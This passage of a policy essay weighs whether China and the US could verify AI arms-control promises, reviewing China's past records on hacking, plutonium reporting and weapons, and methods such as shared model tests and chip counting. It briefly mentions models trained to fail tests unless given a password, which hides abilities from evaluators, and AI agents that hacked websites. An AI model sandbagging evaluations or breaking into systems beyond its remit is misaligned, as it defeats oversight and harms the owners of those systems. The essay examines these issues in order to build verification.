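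This publicity also depended on Anthropic having a grievance, the will to fight and the money for lawyers. If the Pentagon and a willing developer secretly exceeded an agreed limit on training, neither would have any reason to sue, and the records would be classified. The public would then depend on a whistleblower, a journalist or a member of Congress with access to secrets to reveal the breach. Americans have all of these, but the Anthropic case is not evidence that they would catch it.

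### A difference of degree or of kind

On one reading, China and the United States differ only in degree. Both governments want the military power that private AI offers, exempt their militaries from civilian AI rules, and have laws for compelling companies in an emergency. Both have punished a company whose leaders defied them. Asia Times concludes that the contest is mainly about which country can exploit private technology "more effectively — and more legitimately". The September ruling strengthens this reading because it gives the Pentagon a lawful way to exclude a developer over the safety limits built into its products. Henderson wrote that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

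Beijing has another reason to see little difference. Lin's order enforced the rights of an American company, and it would not help a foreign government if Washington broke a promise to it.

On the other reading, China and the United States differ in kind. A company in the United States refused the army, published its reasons, sued and won one of two cases, and its shares now trade in New York. Such resistance can matter to a treaty even when parts of it fail, because observers inside a country can catch breaches that foreign intelligence misses, whereas China's leaders face no such observers at home.

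The evidence shows a clear difference between the two countries on the fourth point, mainly in how freely outsiders can expose what the executive would prefer to hide. Outsiders in the United States can find and publish such information, while people in China do so at great personal risk. There is much weaker evidence that American outsiders can stop a president who invokes national security.

American and Chinese companies do differ on refusal, but the difference is less secure than it looked in August. An American company can refuse openly, though the full appeals court may soon make the consequences more or less severe. There is still no public Chinese case comparable to Anthropic's.

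The American military visibly gets more from frontier developers than the PLA does, and its exemptions are no narrower. Sceptics therefore cannot use China's military interest, or its exemption for the army, as grounds for trusting Beijing less than Washington. They can, however, point to the secrecy in which a Chinese breach would take place. An American promise to slow down would be easier to check because the United States is more open, but Trump has ruled out making one.

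## What China did with earlier promises of restraint

Beijing has already made promises that its own spies, soldiers and state companies had to keep. Four of them resemble promises that other governments might want on frontier AI. In the late 1990s China and eight other countries agreed to publish how much civilian plutonium they held. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack foreign companies to help its own. In 2018 Chinese diplomats called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, and in 2024 Xi agreed with Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

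### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

Xi and Obama announced the hacking accord on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Each promised that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to Conventus Law (2015), a legal news site. Both governments could therefore keep hacking for military and political intelligence. Either could also deny responsibility for a theft by freelance hackers if it had not knowingly supported them.

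The Americans gave up little by making the promise, since Obama told reporters that his government did not spy for commercial gain. Xi had more to give up, but he was under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets, its first such charges against another state's personnel. A week before the visit, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show Beijing that he was more than "mildly upset".

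The accord provided for no inspectors. Instead, senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Evidence from the victims was a better check on compliance. Hackers leave traces on the networks they break into, so an American security company can discover a Chinese breach without visiting China.

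FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the most detailed public count. The American security company followed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. More than 70 took place in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said China seemed to be keeping its word.

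The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit, and FireEye did not credit the accord with it. Activity dropped further just before he arrived, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassing discoveries during the visit. FireEye's analysts thought Xi had contributed to the decline by centralising the PLA's hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. They also thought it mattered that security companies and journalists had exposed the hackers' methods, and that Washington had begun to bring charges and threaten sanctions. The decline began soon after the charges against the PLA officers, which is consistent with American pressure having worked. But the timing fits Xi's reforms almost as well, and the count cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

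The count may also exaggerate the fall. FireEye knew mainly about its own customers and the break-ins it investigated. Companies often discover intrusions months late, so the figures for the last few months are probably too low. The count would also miss hackers who had learned to hide. One group replaced its main tool with others that were harder to detect after a report exposed it in late 2014.

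Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the accord. Some of these intrusions look like violations of the accord and others are ambiguous. One group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company, probably to steal the software. Others entered four semiconductor-related firms, but FireEye saw no theft there, and the accord prohibited theft rather than entry.

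Later American charges are stronger evidence that China broke the promise. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies in at least a dozen US states, in a campaign that lasted into 2018. They allegedly worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. Britain and other allies also blamed China. Beijing denied the accusation. Neither man has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

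Other charges from that period are weaker evidence of whether China kept the accord because they concern older conduct. In October 2018 the department charged officers from the ministry's Jiangsu branch over a scheme to steal jet-engine technology, but the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before Xi made his promise.

The people charged in 2014 were soldiers, and those charged in 2018 were intelligence officers and their contractors. Many Western analysts conclude that the ministry took over most commercial spying after Xi's reforms moved the PLA's hackers into a new force and gave them more military work. If they are right, the PLA may largely have kept the promise while another part of the party-state broke it, and a foreign government that watched only the PLA would have thought the accord was working.

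Beijing could also defend some thefts as military espionage, which the accord allowed. FireEye's analysts often saw hackers take material with both commercial and military uses, such as navigation technology. They could not classify a theft with confidence unless they knew who used the data afterwards. Military-civil fusion makes thefts harder to classify because it gives almost any advanced industrial secret a possible military use.

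### Civil nuclear power and the missing plutonium reports

The National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of China's environment ministry, licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Foreign experts reviewed it in 2010 and 2016 through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and judged it effective while recommending improvements. But the regulator's job is to prevent accidents, and outsiders depend on what China volunteers for assurance that plutonium from a power station does not end up in a bomb.

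IAEA inspectors work in China under a "voluntary offer" agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. China chooses which civilian plants are eligible for inspection, and the agency picks some of them to inspect. The other four recognised nuclear powers have similar arrangements, so this part of China's record is normal for a nuclear power.

China made a more specific promise about plutonium. Under guidelines the IAEA published in 1998, the five nuclear powers, along with Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, publish a yearly figure for their civilian stocks of separated plutonium, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. Nobody audits the figures. China first declared a stock, of 13.8 kilograms, for the end of 2010 and had 40.9 kilograms by the end of 2016, according to *Countries*, a survey by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts.

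China then stopped reporting. By 2 March 2026 it had filed none of the eight reports for 2017 to 2024, although all the other countries had filed for 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The guidelines are voluntary, so China broke no treaty. The United States also filed no report for 2023, on a stock of about 49 tonnes, more than a thousand times what China last declared. But it resumed the following year and included some of the missing data.

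China stopped reporting just as its figures were about to become more important. In 2017, the first year without a report, it began building the CFR-600, a breeder reactor, at Xiapu on the coast of Fujian province. The reactor is designed to produce more plutonium than it uses once it runs on plutonium fuel. Neutrons escaping from the core turn some of the uranium-238 in a surrounding blanket into plutonium-239. If the operators remove the blanket early, the plutonium is suitable for weapons and fairly easy to separate.

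The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in October 2025 that one CFR-600 could make 130 to 165 kilograms of such plutonium a year. The higher figure comes from halving the planned output of Superphénix, a French breeder about twice as powerful, and the lower one from scaling up Monju, a smaller Japanese reactor. Even the lower figure is more than three times the last stock China declared. One reactor's output would add about 5 percent a year to China's military stock, which the fissile materials panel estimates at 2.9 tonnes for some 600 warheads. If all of that stock is in warheads, each contains a little under 5 kilograms, and at that amount per warhead one reactor could supply roughly 30 new warheads a year.

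China says its CFR-600 reactors are civilian, and it has a civilian reason to build them. It plans to fuel them regularly with plutonium recycled from ordinary power stations by the mid-2030s. But the Pentagon reported in 2023 that China had also described the CFR-600 as a "national defense investment project", subject to the regulations for military nuclear facilities.

The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company behind the reactors, also works for the nuclear weapons programme. It makes civilian fuel at two complexes, Plants 504 and 814, that once produced uranium for bombs. Despite this overlap, the recent growth at these sites has a civilian explanation. Hui Zhang (2026), a nuclear specialist who tracks the sites by satellite, calculates that China's enrichment capacity will soon reach about 14.4 million units a year, almost exactly what its power stations will need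 if the country meets the current five-year plan's target for 2030.

Specialists also disagree about how far Russia's rules prevent military use of the CFR-600s. Russia supplied the highly enriched uranium for the first reactor on condition that China would not use the fuel, or anything made with it, for military purposes. The institute notes that the 2018 agreement covers one "demonstration" reactor and does not mention the second. Hui Zhang cites an industry source who says the second reactor also runs on Russian fuel. If so, the omission matters less than the institute suggests, because Russia's export rules and its 1996 treaty with China forbid military use of any nuclear material Russia supplies. The institute's other objection is harder to answer. Russia would have to discover a violation and then confront a country on which it depends for oil sales and for goods it needs in its war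 in Ukraine.

Outsiders have trouble telling even whether the second reactor is running. Hui Zhang thinks trial operation probably began in autumn 2026, without an official announcement. Thermal satellite images from October are consistent with that, but the two reactors discharge their cooling water through the same outlet, so warm water alone does not show which one is working. Inspectors would have a similar problem judging an AI training run from a data centre's electricity use.

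No public evidence shows that China has put civilian plutonium into weapons, but China has not kept its promise to disclose its stock. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, defends the government's approach in general terms. It argues that each country should decide voluntarily how open to be, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. A rival that doubts those intentions would learn more from the plutonium figures.

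### A ban on using autonomous weapons

China's promise on autonomous weapons was narrow from the start. On 13 April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva, its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of activist groups, counted China among 26 countries that supported a ban. But the delegation stressed that its proposal was "limited to use only", according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to test fully autonomous drone swarms.

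A promise not to use a weapon could lose its value within two days of fighting if it still allows development and stockpiling, because an army that already has the weapon can start using it at once. Still, states do make such promises. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons bans their use and transfer but not their development, and China cited it in 2016 as a model for rules on autonomous weapons. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first also leaves it free to build them.

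The more serious weakness is the definition. A few days before its announcement, China submitted a paper listing five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind. For each characteristic, the table gives an example of a weapon that would lack it.

| Characteristic in China's 2018 paper | A weapon without it |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | A drone that destroys unmanned radar stations |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A swarm whose operator can redirect it during an attack |
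| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Any weapon with a working off switch |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | A drone that can usually tell soldiers from civilians |
| It learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | A missile whose software never changes after it leaves the factory |

Kania reads the list as cumulative, so a weapon without any one of the five characteristics would fall outside the ban. No sensible army would want a weapon with all five, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. In 2011 the PLA's own dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. China's ban would permit most weapons that fit the PLA's definition.

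Kania suspected that Beijing wanted to put pressure on democracies, whose voters care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open. She also thought the PLA was unlikely to release lethal weapons it couldn't control, because its commanders insist on central control. Both can be true, and if they are, China gave up very little by making the promise.

China kept to much the same position at later meetings. In a working paper, China (2022) called for a balance between "legitimate defense development" and humanitarian concerns. The paper divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the same five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time. In 2023 China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague, but it abstained that December when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons.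 It declined to endorse a more detailed plan at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States refused to sign.

In its November 2025 white paper, the government goes further than it did in Geneva in one respect. It calls for people to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, which is broader than a ban on machines that nobody can switch off. It also says China will not join an AI arms race, but in the same section it commits to advancing "military intelligence", meaning the PLA's use of AI, in line with world trends. The section does not define human control, rule out any particular weapon or propose a way to check compliance. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected the document to disappoint readers who wanted more openness about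 China's arsenal and strategy.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if China allowed it. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval before attacking, and the wreckage may not show which setting the army chose. There is no public evidence that China has used a weapon that its 2018 ban would cover, but the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had little occasion to break the promise.

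### Human control over nuclear weapons

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording. The Chinese government published a similar account. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and American officials had urged China to join them. The statement is one sentence in the record of a meeting, with no definitions, complaints procedure or provision for inspection.

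If a satellite detected a possible attack on China, one program might assess whether the missiles were real, another might estimate where they would land, and a third might recommend a response. The leader would have perhaps fifteen minutes to approve or reject it. He would still make the decision, so China would keep its promise, but almost everything he knew about the attack might come from the software. A broader promise could cover the warning systems too, but neither government has made one.

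China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report to other members of the treaty, that China is improving early warning, command and rapid response. It also describes a highly centralised system in which nuclear forces raise their alert level and respond only on the orders of the Central Military Commission.

That centralisation is the best reason to believe the promise, since Xi has little to gain by handing his most important military decision to a machine. He might gain something if he feared a surprise attack could kill China's leaders before they gave an order. Soviet leaders had that fear and built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if Moscow was destroyed, though a small crew still took part. China has never publicly acknowledged a similar system.

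Nobody outside China can check whether it has one. A foreign inspector would have to examine the software and procedures of the nuclear command, which no nuclear power would allow. Ordinary talks might at least have let each side ask questions, but China had suspended arms control consultations with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The American half of the promise is equally unverified, although Congress can question American commanders about it.

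### Which promises held

The table sets out what outsiders can observe, what China could gain by breaking each promise and what other countries did.

| Promise | What outsiders can observe | What China could gain by breaking it | What others did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking | Break-ins on victims' own networks | Trade secrets for many industries | The US promised the same, at little cost | Fewer detected intrusions, then US allegations of new thefts |
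| Yearly plutonium reports | Satellite images, and whatever China declares | Secrecy about material it could use in weapons | The other eight countries filed for 2024 | No report since the one for 2016 |
| No use of fully autonomous weapons | Very little before a war | Little, given the narrow definition | The US rejected a ban | No known breach |
| Human control over nuclear use | Almost nothing | Little, unless its leaders fear a surprise attack | The US promised the same | No known breach |

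Promises seem to have held best where China had little to gain by breaking them, as one would expect from weighing the gains and risks of cheating. But outsiders can hardly check the two promises with no known breach, so the pattern in the table may only reflect breaches that went undetected.

Visibility has a mixed record. Outsiders could observe commercial hacking better than anything else in the table. It apparently continued anyway, but they caught it and could respond with charges and public accusations. China could stop its plutonium reports at any time, and it did so when it had more to hide. Inspection seems likely to last longer if a state cannot end it without obviously breaking a binding agreement.

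Reciprocity is the weakest explanation for China's conduct in these cases. China did not resume its plutonium reports in response to other countries' reports, and American opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons did not lead China to withdraw its support in 2018. The threat of punishment had more effect, if American pressure caused the drop in hacking in 2014 and 2015. None of these cases involved a promise by two rivals to both give up something valuable, which a limit on frontier AI would require.

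A limit on training large models would most resemble the plutonium reports. The training would take place inside China, at companies or laboratories with both civilian and military customers, and its military value could grow after the promise was made. A promise not to use AI for cyberattacks would be closer to the hacking accord, because foreign victims could find some of the evidence themselves. They would still struggle to prove that an AI system carried out the attack, or which Chinese agency was behind it.

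Four cases can't settle which explanation is right. China had different reasons to comply in each, several conditions changed at once, and it is easier to establish that a report is missing than that hackers received a secret order. China's record would also look better if the cases included the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds its members to accept inspection. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections under the convention, more than any other member according to the white paper, and 508 of those were at civilian industrial sites. Adding the South China Sea would make the record look worse. At the news conference where he and Obama announced the hacking accord, Xi also said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, and China later installed missiles there.

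## The US-China talks of 2026 and what could be checked

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They agreed that their governments would keep talking about its risks and warn each other of serious incidents. They published no promise to limit what either country builds or uses.

### Three summits, two accounts

The Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the Beijing summit in May. Some weeks later, Washington had still issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the officials who would run the talks. American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this to staffing by generalists who had neither the technical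 skill to judge frontier models nor authority over them.

The first session of the new dialogue took place in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it as part of the regular trade talks, according to a Commerce Ministry statement carried by Wallstreetcn. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts.

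| Summit | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between the governments on AI | No matching statement in the following weeks |
| Washington, September | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents |
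| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control | Bessent's report of an agreement on military decisions, and Trump's of "joint guardrails" |

The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text kept the usual term. Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people. The two governments would need a common definition before they could specify which systems a limit covers.

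Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen talks, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent's wording varied within one interview, which Frudd (2026) quotes at length in *Bessent*. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then of AI not acting alone in "major military actions", and later of people taking part before a major operation starts. The broadest version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, and the narrowest might cover only the order that begins a campaign. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

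Officials scheduled the dialogue's next session for 27 November, again under the trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. In a 24 November Caixin article, Gilad Abiri still described the session as upcoming and argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. There is no confirmed public account of the session or any result.

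The published plans were modest. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the Chinese text from September nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions testing. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides grade AI risks on a common scale and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do when a government fails to report one. Penalising a government for not reporting would go further than anything either side has announced.

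Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant who attended the Shenzhen business summit, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Warnings without restraint

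A channel for warnings does not commit either government to restraint, since each could report every accident promptly and still train larger models, use them to break into foreign networks and build them into weapons. Some American officials do not want the talks to produce such a commitment. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

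The channel may still be useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a breach was not a deliberate attack, but a direct line would let them try.

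The US and Chinese governments have not defined what counts as an AI incident. Before the Washington summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House published no definition, as Stan notes. It is also unclear what a notification would contain, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A company's runaway agent would probably qualify as an incident, but a secret training run that went as planned would not, even if it broke a future limit.

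Regular warnings could help build trust, but the channel would show only whether a government admits to accidents. Beijing can admit a company's mistake far more easily than it can admit that the army has broken an agreement.

### Who would answer in Beijing

Neither government has announced who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting. In October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would next meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn. Because He Lifeng leads the dialogue through the trade talks, the Commerce Ministry may run it. The CAC would be a more natural choice for incidents at companies, since it already regulates the companies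 and works with China's cyber emergency centre.

None of these bodies can speak for the PLA, which Asia Society considers a central weakness of the talks. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can judge a frontier model rarely have the power to act on what they find. China's commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks but cannot make the military, security and planning systems follow an agreement. The natural partner for foreign scientists is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but American officials would find it awkward to work with one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because it is on the US Entity List.

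The PLA has its own route to AI companies. Since 2018 the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm has had "rapid response groups" in cities such as Shenzhen, Xi'an and Chongqing. They look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. Asia Society says they seem to have kept working through the recent purges. The army may therefore learn about a new civilian model early, while the civilian official on the hotline has no information about how the army uses it.

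If AI agents on servers in Hangzhou broke into an American port's control system, Washington could use the channel to ask what happened. If the CAC staffed the channel, its duty officer could question the companies it regulates and might have an answer within hours. But if a PLA unit or an intelligence contractor had run the agents, he could learn the truth only if his superiors decided to tell him, and he might sincerely report the operation as a company accident. American officials would know this, so they could believe his account of a company's mistake but would have little reason to rely on his assurance that the army was not involved.

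Bessent has a similar problem, since the Treasury does not command the Pentagon. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. An incident involving soldiers might go through that channel instead, though Beijing has cut off contacts of this kind before, as it did with the arms control talks in 2024.

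Asia Society's diagnosis of the practical difficulties is persuasive, but it could make the problem look more administrative than it is. China could create a single expert agency for frontier AI within a year, but that agency would still answer to the leaders who command the PLA. Better staffing would improve China's answers about companies, but other governments would need to check anything else themselves.

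### Testing models together

In a shared evaluation, testers from both countries would give a model the same tasks and compare the results with an agreed limit. To measure hacking ability, they might build a practice network with known weaknesses and count how often the model breaks in without help. To test knowledge relevant to biological weapons, they might ask it questions that only specialists can answer and have experts mark the replies.

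Governments can already run such tests on sensitive subjects. American nuclear laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society. Chinese and American officials are not known to have tested a model together.

American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day of its release and run any test they like, and Chinese testers can do the same with American ones. Unpublished models are harder to check. Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without access to it, but officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up", because the United States was ahead. Asia Society expects nuclear, biological and chemical risks to be the easiest place to start,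 since neither government wants other groups to get such weapons. Hacking is harder to discuss while Washington is accusing Beijing of attacks on American infrastructure.

A test also shows only how a model behaves during the test. Researchers have trained language models to do badly on a test unless the prompt includes a password. A developer could hide an ability the same way, or add it after the test with brief extra training.

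Military-civil fusion makes it easy for a laboratory to submit a safe version of a model for testing while a PLA unit uses a more dangerous one. Testers could compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. Matching fingerprints would prove that two copies were identical, but the PLA would have to let inspectors compute the fingerprint of its own copy. Shared tests can therefore check a promise about what companies release, but not about what the army uses.

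### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the records of its computing work with what the developer declared. The hard part is telling a genuine record from a forged one without revealing the developer's secrets to a rival.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model's weights as they are at that moment.
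2. The developer keeps the matching weights, along with the training data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read the fingerprints.
4. On a computer that both sides trust, they repeat a short stretch of the training that the developer declared.
5. If the result does not match the next saved weights, the developer has to explain why.

Random sampling makes this efficient. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 30 chips at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30), provided the chips' records were intact.

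Shavit and two colleagues later tested methods of checking training records on small language models, and the methods caught many kinds of cheating. No one has publicly demonstrated them on a frontier training run against a state trying to deceive the inspectors. The chips, including those Huawei makes in China, would also need secure software to save the fingerprints, so Beijing's engineers would have to help build the system.

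The sampling works only at sites that inspectors can enter. If the 1,000 chips were in an undeclared PLA building, checking every chip at the declared site would not find them. Chinese law is another obstacle because it has separate rules for military and secret networks. An official who wanted to keep inspectors out could ask a laboratory to take on a small military contract and then declare some of its servers secret. To prevent that, a treaty would need to specify in advance which machines inspectors may examine, regardless of who is using them.

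The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a legal model for inspecting undeclared sites. Any member, including China, can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including a military base. No member is known to have made such a demand, possibly because governments fear a retaliatory demand or the embarrassment of finding nothing. China has long accepted routine inspections by foreign inspectors at declared factories, but that record doesn't show whether it would accept a surprise inspection of a PLA computing centre.

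### Counting chips

A limit on training would be easier to enforce if both governments knew how many advanced chips existed and who had them. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number, and owners would report sales, moves and breakdowns. Inspectors would then try to locate a random sample of the chips. The count would give an upper limit on how much training a country could do.

A small error in counting chips could hide a large training run. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the arithmetic that training uses, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would do about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, more than three times the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s (an invented figure), inspectors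 who lost track of 1 percent of them would miss enough chips for that run.

The chips are already hard to track, as the PLA's request for export-controlled H100s suggests. Bessent has said that Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while they build up a supply of their own chips. As that supply grows, foreigners would depend more on China's figures for how many chips it has. Those figures might be poor even if Beijing were honest, because Chinese companies have reportedly resisted the state's attempts to inventory their data and might also resist listing their chips.

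Engineers have proposed checking a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built optional software to help customers locate their chips. Beijing is suspicious of such features. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained tracking functions, which the company denied.

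Location checks can detect a chip that has left the country, but they would not distinguish a company's server room in Beijing from a PLA building across the street. They would also miss civilian chips lent to the army. The US government sees the same gap in its export controls, and on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times. To detect chips lent to the army, inspectors would have to examine what the chips were being used for as well as where they were.

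Private auditors could check some of the paperwork, but they may face legal trouble in China. Shortly before the Miami summit, three US government bodies warned in an official notice that new Chinese regulations could create risks for companies that verify their supply chains, Sky News Arabia reported. Beijing said the rules did not target any country. A treaty would have to explicitly exempt chip auditors from the rules.

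### Electricity, heat and satellites

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. From these images, and without anyone's consent, analysts can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove and work out how much computing the site could support. Epoch AI, a research organisation, already publishes such estimates for large data centres, using building permits as well as satellite images.

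The method's main limit is that it can miss smaller sites. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. A site that size is hard to hide. But 10,000 chips need only 14 megawatts, which could pass for an ordinary factory's demand. A developer can also split a training run between several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre.

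Satellites can find a military site as easily as a civilian one, so fusion does not defeat satellite monitoring as it does declared inspections. A PLA command could still hide a medium-sized cluster in a factory or underground, and foreign intelligence agencies would then need other clues, such as new power lines or equipment deliveries. The more common problem would be a civilian data centre in plain view that did some work for the army, because satellite images cannot show whether a building is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

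### Whistleblowers

An engineer can report things that no satellite can see, such as a hidden training run or an order to falsify records. Proposals for AI treaties therefore include protected ways for staff to contact an international body, and asylum for those who need it. No agreement on AI between governments has such a system yet. Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes before. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents then abducted him, and a court sent him to prison.

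A big training run needs many people, which makes a forbidden one harder to hide. Suppose 200 people know about such a run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. If fear lowers each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 18 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a state could gain by frightening its engineers.

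Chinese secrecy law is well suited to deterring whistleblowers. An engineer who told foreigners about a PLA project could face a long prison sentence, and officials can stop staff from leaving the country, as they did with the founders of Manus. Fusion should make leaks more likely because more civilians may know about military work, but it also lets officials bring those civilians under the secrecy rules. An honest government could make whistleblowing more useful by exempting reports of treaty violations from its secrecy law, but Beijing has not proposed this.

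### What could be checked now

Inspectors would need to catch only enough breaches to make cheating not worth the risk. With today's methods, they could get close to that for some promises about companies, but not for most promises about the army.

| Promise | Could outsiders check it now? | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish open-weight models that fail an agreed test | Yes, by downloading and testing them | Hidden abilities, and models that stay private |
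| Not to export the weights of the strongest models | Partly, since public releases are visible | Private copies sent to a customer or another government |
| Not to train above a set size | Only roughly, and mainly at very large sites | Runs split between sites, or hidden in ordinary work |
| Not to use AI in cyberattacks | Partly, from traces on victims' networks | Whether AI did the work, and who ordered it |
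| To keep people in charge of major military operations | No | Almost everything before a war, and much during one |

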